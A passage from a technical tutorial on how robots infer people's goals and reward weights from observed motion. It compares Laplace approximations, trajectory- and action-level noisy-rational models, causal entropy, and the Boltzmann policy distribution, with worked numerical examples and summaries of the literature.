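Dragan and Srinivasa also took the recorded motions and moved the object that wasn't the target, to find where the predictor fails. One failure occurs when two goals lie on the same line from the start. In the table scene, a saucer at (3, 0) would lie between the hand and the box. While the hand stays exactly on the line, it has made no detour for either goal, so the excess-cost rule gives both the same probability until the hand reaches the saucer. When the hand wobbles off the line, the rule gives the box a higher probability, because a person heading for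 the saucer has less distance left to correct the wobble. Real hands always wobble, so the rule is biased towards the farther goal.

The researchers suggest a prior that favours closer goals when goals are aligned. Part of the bias, however, comes from dropping the determinants. Suppose the cost is squared speed and the hand covers one unit per time step, so that a trip takes three steps to the saucer and six to the box. After two steps, with the hand at (2, 0), the excess cost is zero for both goals, but the full formula gives the saucer 67%. This is because people reaching for the saucer have one step left and are mostly near the line by then, while people reaching for the box can still be farther from it. If the hand is at (2, 0.5) and β = 3, the excess-cost rule gives the box 64%, whereas the full formula gives the saucer 53%. The determinants don't cancel, even though both goals have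 the same quadratic cost, because the trips differ in length.

Moving the objects around also showed that the predictor in some cases wrongly favoured the object farthest to the right. A more accurate integral would not fix this error, because the cost function didn't match how people moved. Some users moved the robot one joint at a time, which is an easy way to control an arm but produces long, angular paths.

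### Expanding around the demonstration

Finding the optimal trajectory for every hypothesis is practical with two objects on a table, but it takes much more computation when a robot is learning reward weights, because each new set of weights needs a new plan. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid planning by expanding the reward around the trajectory the person demonstrated.

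They describe a trajectory by its actions u and write r(u) for its total reward. For any other sequence of actions ũ,

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀ(ũ − u) + ½ (ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

The gradient stays in the formula this time, because a person's motion is rarely exactly at a peak of the reward. Completing the square and integrating gives a Gaussian integral as before. The term r(u) appears in both the numerator and the normaliser and cancels, leaving, with β absorbed into the reward,

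log P(u | θ) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (k/2) log 2π

Near a peak, the reward curves downwards in every direction, which makes H negative definite and the first term zero or negative. The size of this term is the reward the person could still gain by moving to the top of the fitted peak. It is a local version of the excess cost, computed from slope and curvature without a planner. The second term is larger when the peak is sharper, as with the determinant in the mug example. Together, the two terms favour reward weights that put the demonstration close to the top of a sharp peak.

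Expanding at the optimum and expanding at the demonstration give identical answers when the reward is quadratic. Otherwise the answers can differ greatly, and papers do not always distinguish the two expansions clearly. *Diversity in Action* (2020), on learning the rewards of several interacting agents, describes Laplace's method as an expansion around the observed data and cites both Levine and Koltun and the journal version of Dragan and Srinivasa's work, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). In the 2012 paper, however, Dragan and Srinivasa expand around the optimal trajectory.

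Levine and Koltun's likelihood requires only *local optimality*, meaning that no small change would improve the motion. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a slow route to the destination. A method that compares the drive with all other routes has to account for the slow route, perhaps by inferring that the driver dislikes the faster road. The local method uses only how the driver took the turns, so it infers nothing from the choice of route, even when that choice was a good one.

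The slowest part of computing the likelihood is H⁻¹g, which takes time proportional to the cube of the path's length. Levine and Koltun speed this up by using the fact that the reward at each moment depends only on the state and action at that moment, and that an action can't affect earlier states. If one also ignores the second derivatives of the states with respect to the actions, which means treating the dynamics as linear near the demonstration, two passes along the path are enough to solve for H⁻¹g, so the time grows only in proportion to the path's length. In their experiments, the exact and simplified versions gave similar results.

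A demonstration can also lie in a valley of the reward instead of on a peak, for example when the current weights reward closeness to an obstacle that the person is steering around. The determinant of −H may then be negative, which makes its logarithm undefined. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that curves downwards equally in every direction, double its weight until every demonstration lies on a peak, and gradually reduce the weight to zero as the real weights improve.

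They compared their method with Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method, run on a grid. In a simulated navigation task, a point moved around a plane with one region of high reward surrounded by four pits. Demonstrations were either globally or only locally optimal. The researchers used the learned reward to plan paths from 32 new starting points and measured how much true reward these paths lost. With locally optimal demonstrations, the new method converged to the right behaviour, while the maximum-entropy method did not, however many demonstrations it received. On a simulated robot arm, the grid became intractable with more than two joints, whereas the new method's running time grew moderately with the number of joints and its accuracy hardly changed.

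Only the last experiment used human demonstrations. People drove a simulated car in three styles, in 13-second examples, and the researchers compared paths generated from the learned rewards with drives they had held back. The match was very close for the aggressive style, with average speeds of 158.1 and 158.2 km/h, but weaker for the tailgating style, where the learned driver averaged 97.5 km/h and the human 115.3 km/h. Nobody knows these drivers' true reward weights, so the experiment shows that the learned rewards can reproduce a style of driving but not that they are correct.

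### A Gaussian over trajectories or over reward weights

In statistics, "Laplace approximation" often refers to a Gaussian fitted to the posterior over the reward weights θ. It is centred on the most probable weights, and its covariance comes from the Hessian of the log posterior at that point. The calculation has the same form as Laplace's method for the normaliser, but its variable is θ, which may have five dimensions, instead of the trajectory, which may have 350. A robot can use Laplace's method on trajectories to estimate the likelihood and then represent the posterior in any form. With a short list of goals, the posterior is just a few probabilities, so a Gaussian over θ is unnecessary.

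Either approximation can also fail when the other is accurate. In the mug example, suppose the robot doesn't know the weight k on staying near the line, starts with a flat prior over positive values, and sees two motions. The cost is quadratic in x, so Laplace's method over trajectories is exact. But the posterior over k has a long tail towards high values. A Gaussian fitted at its peak has a standard deviation equal to the estimate itself, so it puts about 16% of the probability on negative values of k, which would mean that the person wants to stray as far as possible from the line. More observations would narrow this Gaussian, but they would not correct an inaccurate approximation of Z.

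### When one Gaussian is not enough

Suppose a person is reaching for either a plate or a bowl, with equal prior probability. A tall jug stands directly between the hand and the plate, and the routes around its left and right sides are equally good. The bowl is off to the left, and the best route to it begins like the left-hand route to the plate. If the person goes left, the plate's posterior probability should be about 1/3, because nearly everyone who wants the bowl would go left, but only half of those who want the plate would.

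Laplace's method gives 1/2. The plate's integral from the starting position has two equal peaks, but the method finds only one optimal route and counts only the trajectories near it, so its estimate of Z is half the true value. After the person has gone left, only one peak remains, and the method estimates that integral correctly. The earlier error therefore doesn't cancel, and the plate's likelihood is twice what it should be.

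Fitting a Gaussian at each minimum and adding up the results restores the 1/3, provided the robot can find all the minima. That is easy with one jug, but ten obstacles, each passable on two sides, can produce 1,024 routes. *Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (2022), which plans for several interacting agents, applies Laplace's method at every time step and represents the modes with a discrete hidden variable. Levine and Koltun's likelihood also ignores the other route, but it assumes that people improve the first route that comes to mind. If the person did this and never considered going right, then going left is no evidence against the plate, and 1/2 is the correct answer.

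Joint limits cause a different problem, because the gradient is guaranteed to be zero only if the lowest-cost trajectory can move in every direction. A fully straightened elbow can bend one way but not the other, so the lowest-cost posture may sit at the limit with the cost still falling beyond it. The linear term that the derivation dropped then dominates. If the cost rises from the limit with slope a, that direction contributes roughly 1/(βa) to the integral instead of √(2π/(βh)). Even when the slope at the limit is zero, half of the Gaussian covers postures that the arm can't reach, so the formula overestimates Z by a factor of two for each such direction. These errors cancel only if they affect every hypothesis equally.

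Contact is worse because the cost can jump or have a sharp corner where a hand touches a table. The second derivative doesn't exist at a corner, and a numerical estimate of it depends on the spacing of the test points. Levine and Koltun warn that their method is poorly suited to discontinuous features. Designers often smooth the corner, but how sharp they leave it affects the determinant, and therefore the robot's belief about the person.

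The method also gets worse as β falls. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a tutorial on planning by sampling, illustrates the exponential rule with the cost 0.6u² + sin(5πu), which has a row of valleys 0.4 apart. The paper's temperature corresponds to 1/β. At β = 100, a Gaussian fitted to the lowest valley accounts for 99% of the true integral. At β = 10 it accounts for 51%, because the next valleys are only slightly higher. At β = 1 it accounts for 15%, and even fitting a Gaussian to every valley accounts for only 85%, because the ridges between them now have substantial probability. Laplace's method is therefore least accurate for people the robot models as most erratic, such as a novice with a joystick.

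### Comparisons with sampling

Two groups have compared Levine and Koltun's method with sampling on real driving data. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, object that everyday driving is often not even locally optimal, especially when the designer doesn't know in advance which features drivers care about. They add that gradients and inverse Hessians are slow to compute for long trajectories. Their method generates smooth, collision-free trajectories, resamples them so that no region of feature space is overrepresented, and estimates Z from the resulting set. They tested it at roundabouts on 33 trajectories of cars driving freely and 83 pairs of cars that had to negotiate a merge, and report more accurate predictions than Levine and Koltun's method in both cases.

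In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) used two larger sets of highway data and a cost with ten hand-designed features. Their sampler, *Langevin dynamics*, repeatedly adjusts a trajectory to lower its cost and adds random noise, so that it visits low-cost trajectories more often. The table gives the error in the car's predicted position after three seconds, in metres.

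| | Massachusetts highway | NGSIM US-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.02 | 3.08 |
| Laplace's method at the demonstration | 0.99 | 2.80 |
| Cheapest trajectory only | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Sampling | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Laplace's method barely improves on assuming that the car keeps a constant velocity, and after one second on the Massachusetts data it is slightly worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that the approximation isn't accurate enough for a complex cost function. However, the method in the third row, which replaces the samples with the single lowest-cost trajectory, uses no curvature, yet its error on the NGSIM data is about a third of that of Laplace's method. The problem may therefore be less the Gaussian itself than where it is centred, since a real driver's trajectory can be far from any peak of the reward being learned. An expansion around the lowest-cost trajectory might have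 done better, but the comparison didn't include one. Laplace's method was faster than sampling, taking about one minute instead of three for each pass through the Massachusetts training data.

Both comparisons measure, in metres, how well a learned cost predicts where a car will go. They don't show whether the approximate posterior is close to the exact one, which matters when a robot infers goals. The small examples above, which have exact answers, suggest that the approximation can be perfect for one cost and wrong by a factor of two for another.

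*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) avoids the integral by learning an approximate posterior that maps a trajectory directly to probabilities over goals, instead of estimating the normaliser for each goal.

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) keeps the normaliser but computes it from a small set of trajectories, with a rule for how much each one counts. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to people reaching in a plane, with seven candidate cost terms. Letting the weights on these terms change during the reach reduced reconstruction error by 27% on average relative to the baseline, and a single set of changing weights predicted reaches accurately across people and postures. If this result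 extends beyond planar reaching, a fixed cost such as squared speed does not accurately describe how people reach, even when Laplace's method integrates it exactly. The formula for unfinished motions would still work with changing weights, because the costs add up over time, but the robot would also have to estimate how far into the reach the person is.

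## Assigning probabilities to single actions, and how the two forms differ

A reach is also a series of small decisions, and a robot can score those decisions instead of the whole motion. The *policy-space form* compares each action with the other actions available in the same state:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood has this form, where the Q-value Q is the total future reward of an action. The likelihood of a motion is the product of these probabilities over all its steps. The sum in the denominator covers only the actions available at one moment, perhaps eight headings on a grid, so it is much easier to compute than an integral over every possible trajectory. Much of the difficulty moves to computing the Q-values, which depend on everything that could happen after the action.

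Liu and colleagues use this form for their on-screen tasks. The probability of a move grows exponentially with the value of the position it leads to. Their model discounts future reward, so progress towards a distant task counts for less. If the discount factor is 0.9 and movement carries no penalty, one unit of progress is worth about 9% of the task's reward when the task is 2.5 units away, but only 6% when it is six units away. In the table scene, a robot with this model would therefore learn less from a move straight towards the box than from a move straight towards the cup.

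### Ordinary and soft Q-values

To compute a Q-value, the designer has to decide how the person will behave after the current action. *Ordinary Q-values* assume perfect play from then on. If s′ is the state that the action leads to,

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s′), where V*(s) = max Q*(s, a)

Combined with the exponential rule, they describe a slightly inconsistent person, who makes errors at every step but always plans as if there will be no more of them. *Soft Q-values* replace the maximum with the soft maximum:

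Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + V_soft(s′), where V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a))

This is the recursion that adds up all the paths on a grid, and exp(β V_soft(s)) is the sum Z_s from that calculation.

Soft Q-values allow for continued noise by adding the entropy of later choices, a measure of how spread out their probabilities are, to the expected reward. Suppose a fork offers rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1. A noisily rational person takes the better branch 73% of the time, so the average reward is 0.73. The entropy of the choice is 0.58, so the soft value is 1.31, which is more than the 1 that perfect play would earn. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the model describes somebody who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising.

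Neither soft nor ordinary Q-values describe a person who worries about their own future mistakes, who would value the fork at 0.73. Soft values do make a narrow ledge less attractive than a wide pavement, because fewer continuations from the ledge are good, whereas ordinary values ignore the width because they depend only on the best path. As β grows, the bonus for having many good continuations shrinks and the two kinds of value converge.

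### Why soft values reproduce the trajectory-space form

Suppose the dynamics are *deterministic*, meaning that each action leads to one known state. By the definitions above, the log probability of an action under the soft model is

log P(a | s) = β [r(s, a) + V_soft(s′) − V_soft(s)]

Now add this up over a complete motion. The value of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the person arrives and a minus sign when they leave, so it cancels. The value at the goal is zero, which leaves only the total reward and the value of the starting state:

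log P(ξ | θ) = β R(ξ; θ) − β V_soft(start)

The last term is the logarithm of Z, the sum over all trajectories from the start. The product of the action probabilities is therefore exp(βR)/Z, which is the trajectory-space form. If the motion stops partway, at U, the value of U doesn't cancel, and the product is Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for unfinished motions. With deterministic dynamics, scoring whole trajectories and scoring actions with soft Q-values therefore give the same model.

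Gleave and Toyer also prove this with a discount factor. In that case they have to raise the probability of each later action to a smaller power, and the result is no longer a proper probability distribution.

The cancellation fails for ordinary Q-values because a maximum is not the logarithm of the denominator. What remains is

P(a₁, a₂, … | θ) = exp(−β × excess cost) / (N₁ N₂ …)

The numerator is the excess-cost rule. Each N is the sum of exp(−β × loss) over the actions available at that step, where an action's loss is how much worse it is than the best one. N is close to 1 when one action is far better than the rest, and it equals the number of actions when all are equally good. Probabilities based on ordinary Q-values therefore depend on how many good actions the person had at each step, but not on how many good paths followed each action.

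The two forms often give similar probabilities. On the grid with the cup and the box, summing over paths gives the box a probability of about 64% after one straight move, and ordinary Q-values give it 66%.

The difference is larger for the three equally good routes around the table, two on the left and one on the right. Suppose the person first chooses a side and, after going left, chooses between the two left-hand routes. With ordinary Q-values, the probability of going left is 1/2 because both sides lead to the same best reward. With soft Q-values, the second choice adds (log 2)/β to the value of the left side. Under the exponential rule, this doubles the left side's weight at every β, so the probability of going left is 2/3.

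However, ordinary Q-values do not always correct for near-duplicates, because their result depends on where the designer places the decisions. If the designer lets all three routes separate at the first step, the person has three equally good actions and ordinary values also give 2/3. Soft values give 2/3 in both cases because they depend only on the set of complete paths.

### When chance affects the outcome

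The proof fails if an action can have several results. Suppose a person chooses between a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal odds and a sure payment of 6, with β = 1. One way to extend the trajectory-space form is to weight each trajectory by its probability times its exponentiated reward. The gamble's total is ½e¹⁰ + ½e⁰, or about 11,014, and the sure payment's is e⁶, or about 403. The gamble is therefore about 27 times as likely to be chosen under this model, although its average payoff is only 5.

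With Q-values, the model averages over outcomes before taking the exponential. The gamble is worth 5 and the sure payment 6, so the sure payment is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the gamble under the model. Ordinary and soft values are equal here because the person has no choices left after the first decision.

A robot that weights trajectories would misread a sensible person. Suppose a person values the payoffs as stated and takes the sure payment, which is the better choice. The robot starts with equal priors on whether the person values the payoffs as stated or doesn't care about them. The trajectory model gives the choice a probability of only 3.5% under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second, so the robot concludes with 93% confidence that the person is indifferent. With Q-values, it would assign a probability of 59% to the true hypothesis. If the robot has to infer how much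 the sure payment is worth from a person who picks each option half the time, the trajectory model gives 9.3, whereas the correct answer is 5.

This happens because the trajectory model treats chance as something the person can influence. In the example, it gives the winning trajectory a probability of 96.5%. No policy could achieve this with a fair coin, since even a person who always gambles wins only half the time. Gleave and Toyer point out that moving the transition probability inside the exponential turns it into a penalty of −log P, which the model lets the person accept to get the outcome they want. For a fair coin, this penalty is only 0.69.

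The trajectory model also gives almost no weight to bad outcomes. In one of their examples, a shortcut leads with equal odds to the goal, worth 1, or to a state worth −100. Its average reward is −49.5, but exp(−100) is practically zero, so the bad outcome barely affects the total. If the person is impatient enough, the model predicts that they will take the shortcut instead of a slower path that is certain to succeed. This error is dangerous for a robot working near people, because the robot would expect them to accept risks that they are carefully avoiding.

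In general, the trajectory model values a chance event at (1/β) log E[exp(βV)], where E is the average over outcomes. For the gamble this is 6.2 at β = 0.1, 9.3 at β = 1 and 9.9 at β = 10. The model is therefore most wrong when β is high, which represents a highly rational person, whereas Laplace's method is least accurate when β is low, which represents an erratic one. The same formula appears in research that treats planning as probabilistic inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that it produces risk-seeking behaviour. Both that paper and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explain that the agent implicitly assumes it can influence the dynamics, and both remove the error by allowing only distributions whose transition probabilities match the real ones.

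### The causal-entropy correction

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, trace the problem to what a person knows when they act. A person choosing the gamble has not yet seen the coin land, so their choice can't depend on the result. A distribution over complete trajectories covers both the choice and the result, and nothing in the original principle of maximum entropy prevents earlier actions from depending on that result.

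Their correction changes the quantity to be maximised. The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts, one from the person's choices and one from chance. Maximising the total rewards the person for seeking out unpredictable events, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". Even if the model kept the coin fair, the toss would add log 2, or 0.69, to the value of the gamble. *Causal entropy* keeps only the part from the person's choices:

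H = Σ E[−log P(a | what the person has seen so far)]

Ziebart and colleagues maximise this sum while requiring the model to reproduce the average features of the recorded behaviour. They hold the transition probabilities fixed at their true values. The solution is the soft Q-value model with an average over the next state:

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft and the action probabilities keep their earlier definitions. When the dynamics are deterministic, chance contributes no entropy, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the model is then identical to the 2008 maximum-entropy model. When the dynamics are stochastic, the maximum-entropy distribution over paths may not separate into a policy and the true dynamics, according to *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024).

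*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) does not state this condition. It defines a trajectory's probability by its exponentiated reward and equates the resulting distribution with that of a single maximum-entropy policy, in a setting that allows stochastic dynamics. The two are equal when the dynamics are deterministic, but not in the gamble.

Ziebart and colleagues also prove that their model has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log loss, among predictors given only the dynamics and the average features. This guarantee doesn't establish that people choose the way the model describes. For example, the model assumes that people judge a gamble by its average reward, so it would infer the wrong preferences for someone who likes or dislikes risk itself.

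### Continuous actions

A person steering a joystick or accelerating across a room chooses from a continuous range of actions, so the denominator becomes an integral. In one important case it has an exact formula. Suppose the next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state and u is the action, and suppose the cost of each step is quadratic:

(x − θ)ᵀW(x − θ) + uᵀRu

The first term penalises distance from the goal θ and the second penalises effort. Optimal control theory gives the minimum future cost as another quadratic, (x − θ)ᵀF(x − θ), and a standard matrix equation, the Riccati equation, gives F. Completing the square in u then gives

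−Q*(x, u) = (x − θ)ᵀF(x − θ) + (u − u*)ᵀD(u − u*), with D = R + BᵀFB

where u* is the best action. The integral over actions is Gaussian:

∫ exp(β Q*) du = exp(−β (x − θ)ᵀF(x − θ)) (π/β)^(m/2) / √|D|

Here m is the number of values that describe an action. Dividing by this integral cancels the first term of the Q-value, so the person's action has a Gaussian distribution centred on the best action, with covariance (2βD)⁻¹. The robot only has to compare the person's action with the one an optimal controller would have taken for each goal.

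Ordinary and soft values give the same result in this case. The integral multiplies exp(βV*) by the same factor in every state, so the soft value exceeds the ordinary one by a constant, which cancels. Gaussian disturbances of a fixed size also add only a constant to the average future cost. However, these disturbances change the trajectory-weighted model, which again assumes that people can influence them.

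The Gaussian formula also explains why the full Laplace formula gave the saucer a probability of 67% when the hand was at (2, 0), two steps into a trip of three steps to the saucer or six to the box. When each action is scored separately, a person with n steps left chooses the next position from a Gaussian whose peak height is proportional to n/(n − 1). The two observed steps contribute 3/2 × 2/1 = 3 for the saucer and 6/5 × 5/4 = 1.5 for the box, so the odds are two to one for the saucer, or 67%. The action probabilities include the factors that the excess-cost rule leaves out.

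*Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, Wei and Liu, 2023) used the exact formula to infer which of three positions a simulated person was walking towards. The probability of one wrong goal rose at first because that goal lay in roughly the same direction as the right one, but the belief settled on the right goal after about 25 observations. The person also steered away from the robot, which the model treated as noise, so the inference worked despite a known error in the model, though only in simulation. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also used the exact formula, and inferred β along with the goal.

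Obstacles and joint limits rule out the exact formula, but the integral for a seven-joint arm still has only seven dimensions, one for each joint, compared with 350 for the whole trajectory. A robot can estimate this integral with a modest sample of actions or with Laplace's method, as long as it has the value of the state each action leads to.

### When the robot moves the arm too

In *shared autonomy*, a person and a program control one robot together. The two forms are then not equivalent, even though the robot's arm moves predictably, because the person's actions alone no longer determine its path.

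Suppose the robot guesses that the person wants the box and moves the arm from the start to (2, 0) while the person leaves the joystick alone. At β = 1 with path length as the cost, the excess-cost rule gives the box 73%, even though the only evidence is the robot's own movement. The robot helps more because the probability is higher, which moves the arm closer to the box and raises the probability again. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) identifies this positive feedback in methods that use only the starting and current positions.

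They avoid it by multiplying the probabilities of the person's inputs, each computed with soft values for the arm's position at the time. The intermediate values no longer cancel, because the arm doesn't end up where the person's input alone would have taken it. The robot therefore has to keep the whole sequence of inputs, or update its belief after each one. In an example that Javdani and colleagues illustrate, the arm moves by itself at first, and the goal probabilities don't change until the person pushes the joystick.

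The model still assumes that people steer as if they were getting no help. Someone who relaxes their grip because the arm is already moving the right way breaks this assumption, and the robot may wrongly infer that they aren't interested in the goal.

### Computation, changing goals and poor routes

On a small grid, the two forms take similar amounts of computation because each needs one table of values per goal. For an arm, using ordinary Q-values avoids the integral over trajectories but requires finding the best future cost after every alternative action. With two goals, 50 observed moments and 20 sampled actions at each moment, this means solving 2,000 planning problems. The excess-cost rule requires 102, one per goal at each moment plus one per goal from the start. The action-level form therefore has the greatest advantage when a formula gives the future cost, as with straight-line distance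 or a quadratic cost.

The action-level form adapts more easily to a change of goal. If ten moves each favour the cup by three to one, the odds for the cup reach 59,049 to 1. A robot that assumes a fixed goal then needs ten equally clear moves towards the box to return to even odds. Because the likelihood has a separate factor for each action, a designer can add a small probability of switching goals between actions, as Baker and colleagues did in one of their maze models. This works equally well with soft values. It works less well with the formula that uses only the start and the current position, because that formula treats the whole path as one trip, so the robot would have to estimate where the new trip began.

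Both forms penalise a driver for choosing a slow route, even if they drive well along it. In the single-action form, the Q-value of the turn off the fast road includes the whole delay to come, so the turn gets a low probability. Each later action can be the best one available and so get a high probability. The trajectory-space form counts the same delay once, in the total cost. Levine and Koltun's local method, by contrast, ignores the choice of route. A robot that begins watching after the turn sees no evidence of a mistake under either form.

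### The length of a time step

Q-values depend on how finely the designer divides time. As actions get shorter, each affects the future less, so their Q-values approach the same number. Pandya and colleagues note that the Q-value is well defined only in discrete time, and they convert their continuous model of a person's movement into discrete steps before inference.

Whether this affects the inferred goal depends on how the reward is scaled. In the first example with the cup and the box, the hand moved one unit along the x-axis when it could have headed for the cup. The table shows the probability that the goal is the box, at β = 1, if the robot records this movement as one, two or ten equal moves. In the second column, the reward is the distance gained. In the third, the reward depends only on the direction of each move, so a short move counts as much as a long one.

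| Moves recorded | Distance gained | Direction only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 57% | 64% |
| 10 | 57% | 95% |

If the reward depends only on direction, a faster camera makes the robot more confident without any new evidence about the person. The model treats every frame as an independent decision, although the person may have decided only once. Scaling the reward by the distance moved prevents this false confidence, because the difference in reward between actions shrinks as the number of actions grows.

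Soft values on a grid can also become infinite when the squares are small. A soft value depends on a sum over all paths, and that sum is infinite when the penalty for each move is too low. Shrinking the squares lowers the penalty without reducing the number of moves from each square. On a large open grid with eight moves from each square, where the penalty is the side of the square for a straight move and 1.4 times that for a diagonal one, the sum at β = 5 becomes infinite once the sides are shorter than about 0.36 units. Ordinary values remain finite because they use only the best path. To keep soft values finite, the designer has to raise β, limit the length of paths or discount future reward, and each of these changes the model of the person.

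### Evidence for choosing between them

Ziebart and colleagues used simulated agents to compare the causal-entropy model with one that weights trajectories by the probability of their chance events and their exponentiated reward. On a four-by-four grid, three agents chased or avoided one another, and each attempted move succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. In each of six settings, the models were trained on five sequences of 40 steps and then predicted the actions in a sixth. The causal-entropy model's predictions were consistently better. The agents made errors because they planned over randomly chosen periods, so their errors didn't exactly match either model. But the agents judged chance events by their average reward, as the causal-entropy model assumes, which gave that model an advantage it might not have with people.

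*Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) applied causal-entropy models to data from more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving and several weeks of indoor pedestrian movement. These data are poorly suited to comparing the two treatments of chance, because the two models make almost the same predictions when the dynamics are almost deterministic. A driver who turns left, for example, nearly always ends up in the street on the left.

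Laidlaw and Dragan also used data from people playing a cooperative cooking game. They compared the single maximum-entropy policy with a distribution over many policies, which addresses a different question.

None of these studies fits the trajectory-space form and an ordinary Q-value model to the same human motions and compares the inferred goals. The closest evidence is Bobu and colleagues' route experiment, in which extra routes on the right drew far fewer people away from the left than the standard trajectory model predicted. An ordinary Q-value model in which people first choose a side would predict no change, as LESS did. The result is therefore compatible with either ordinary Q-values or a discount for similar routes.

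## Treating the person's policy as unknown

A robot that knows exactly what a person wants may still predict their next move badly, because people tend to repeat their past choices. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a person who walks to the same office every day by one of three routes. Route B has the highest reward, but the person takes the slower route A four days in a row. A robot that knows the reward and uses the trajectory-space form still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first.

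This happens because the trajectory-space form is equivalent to a single policy for each reward (the one built from soft Q-values), and a policy gives the same probabilities whenever the person is in the same state. Past actions can change the prediction only by changing the robot's belief about the reward, and here the robot is already certain of the reward. A model that uses ordinary Q-values has the same limitation. Both models treat each departure from the best action as noise, independent of earlier departures, whereas a person with a habit repeatedly departs in the same way.

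### The Boltzmann policy distribution

Laidlaw and Dragan treat the person's whole policy as the unknown. Their *Boltzmann policy distribution* applies the exponential rule to policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)) μ(π)

J(π) is the expected total reward of following the policy π. The *base measure* μ(π) is the weight that π has before the robot considers the reward. It uses a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state, which assigns weight to the different ways of dividing probability among the available actions. The parameter α sets how consistent the robot expects people to be. When α = 1, every division has equal weight. When α is below 1, most of the weight is on policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. When α is above 1, most of the weight is on policies that spread their choices evenly.

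As the person acts, Bayes' rule raises the probability of policies that would often have produced those actions. The robot then predicts the next action by averaging over the updated distribution:

P(a | s, past) = ∫ π(a | s) p(π | past) dπ

With only routes A and B, a policy is a single number p, the probability of taking A. Suppose J is the reward of one commute, and β times the difference in reward between the routes is 2. The density before the first day is then proportional to exp(−2p) p^(α−1) (1−p)^(α−1). The table shows the predicted probability that the person takes route A next.

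| | Before the first day | After one day on A | After four days on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-space form | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Policy distribution, α = 0.2 | 20% | 71% | 93% |
| Policy distribution, α = 1 | 34% | 54% | 79% |

At α = 0.2, one day on route A is enough to reverse the prediction. The robot learns more slowly at α = 1 because it gives more weight to the possibility that the person chooses afresh each morning.

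These figures depend on how many commutes J covers. If it covers ten, always taking A is worse than always taking B by 20 instead of 2, and observing four days on route A raises the probability that the person always takes A to only about 22% at α = 0.2. A β that suits single trips may therefore be much too high for policies.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) uses the same exponential rule to plan, but considers only *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state. This restriction is the limit of the Boltzmann policy distribution as α approaches zero. Seeing a person take route A one day would then make A certain on every later day, and taking A on Monday and B on Tuesday would have zero probability under every policy. An α of 0.2 avoids both results while still assuming that people are fairly consistent.

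Tolpin also shows how the rule differs from soft Q-values when a person can return to the same state. In the example, one action ends the task with a reward of 1, while the other earns nothing and leads back to the same choice with probability ρ. At β = 1, the policy distribution gives the useless policy a probability of 27% for any ρ. Soft Q-values give the useless action the same probability when ρ is zero, but 78% on every visit when ρ is 0.9, because each return adds another bonus for randomising. The policy distribution has no such bonus, though like soft Q-values it averages over chance before taking the exponential.

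Laidlaw and Dragan point out that people tend to take similar actions in similar states, but their base measure treats each state separately, so only the reward links a person's behaviour in different states. If two decisions contribute to the total reward independently, a habit in one is no evidence about the other. A robot using the exact distribution could observe somebody keeping right in one corridor every day without getting any better at predicting which side they will take in the next corridor.

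### Approximating a distribution over policies

A policy for a grid of 100 squares with five actions in each has 400 free numbers, and J is a complicated function of all of them. Laplace's method is a poor fit here because several very different policies may be about equally good and, when α is below 1, the density is highest at the edges of the space, where some actions have zero probability.

Laidlaw and Dragan instead train a neural network that takes a state s and a *latent vector* z, a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and outputs action probabilities. Each z gives a different policy. The network learns by maximising

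E[β J(π)] + entropy of the policies

This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's distribution is from the target. The first term favours policies that earn a high reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can improve it. The second term favours variety, but it can't be computed directly for a network like this.

To estimate the entropy, they train a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the first network's policies from random ones drawn from the base measure. If training succeeds, the discriminator's score d(π) is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability under the first network to its probability under the base measure. The average score over the first network's policies is the divergence between the two distributions, which equals a constant minus the entropy. They can therefore train the first network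 to maximise the average of β J(π) − d(π) instead.

The discriminator receives only ten states and actions at a time, because with more it could tell the policies apart too easily and training became unstable. It therefore measures variety from short samples rather than the whole policy. Minimising the divergence in this direction penalises the network more for generating improbable policies than for omitting probable ones, so the network may miss some real habits.

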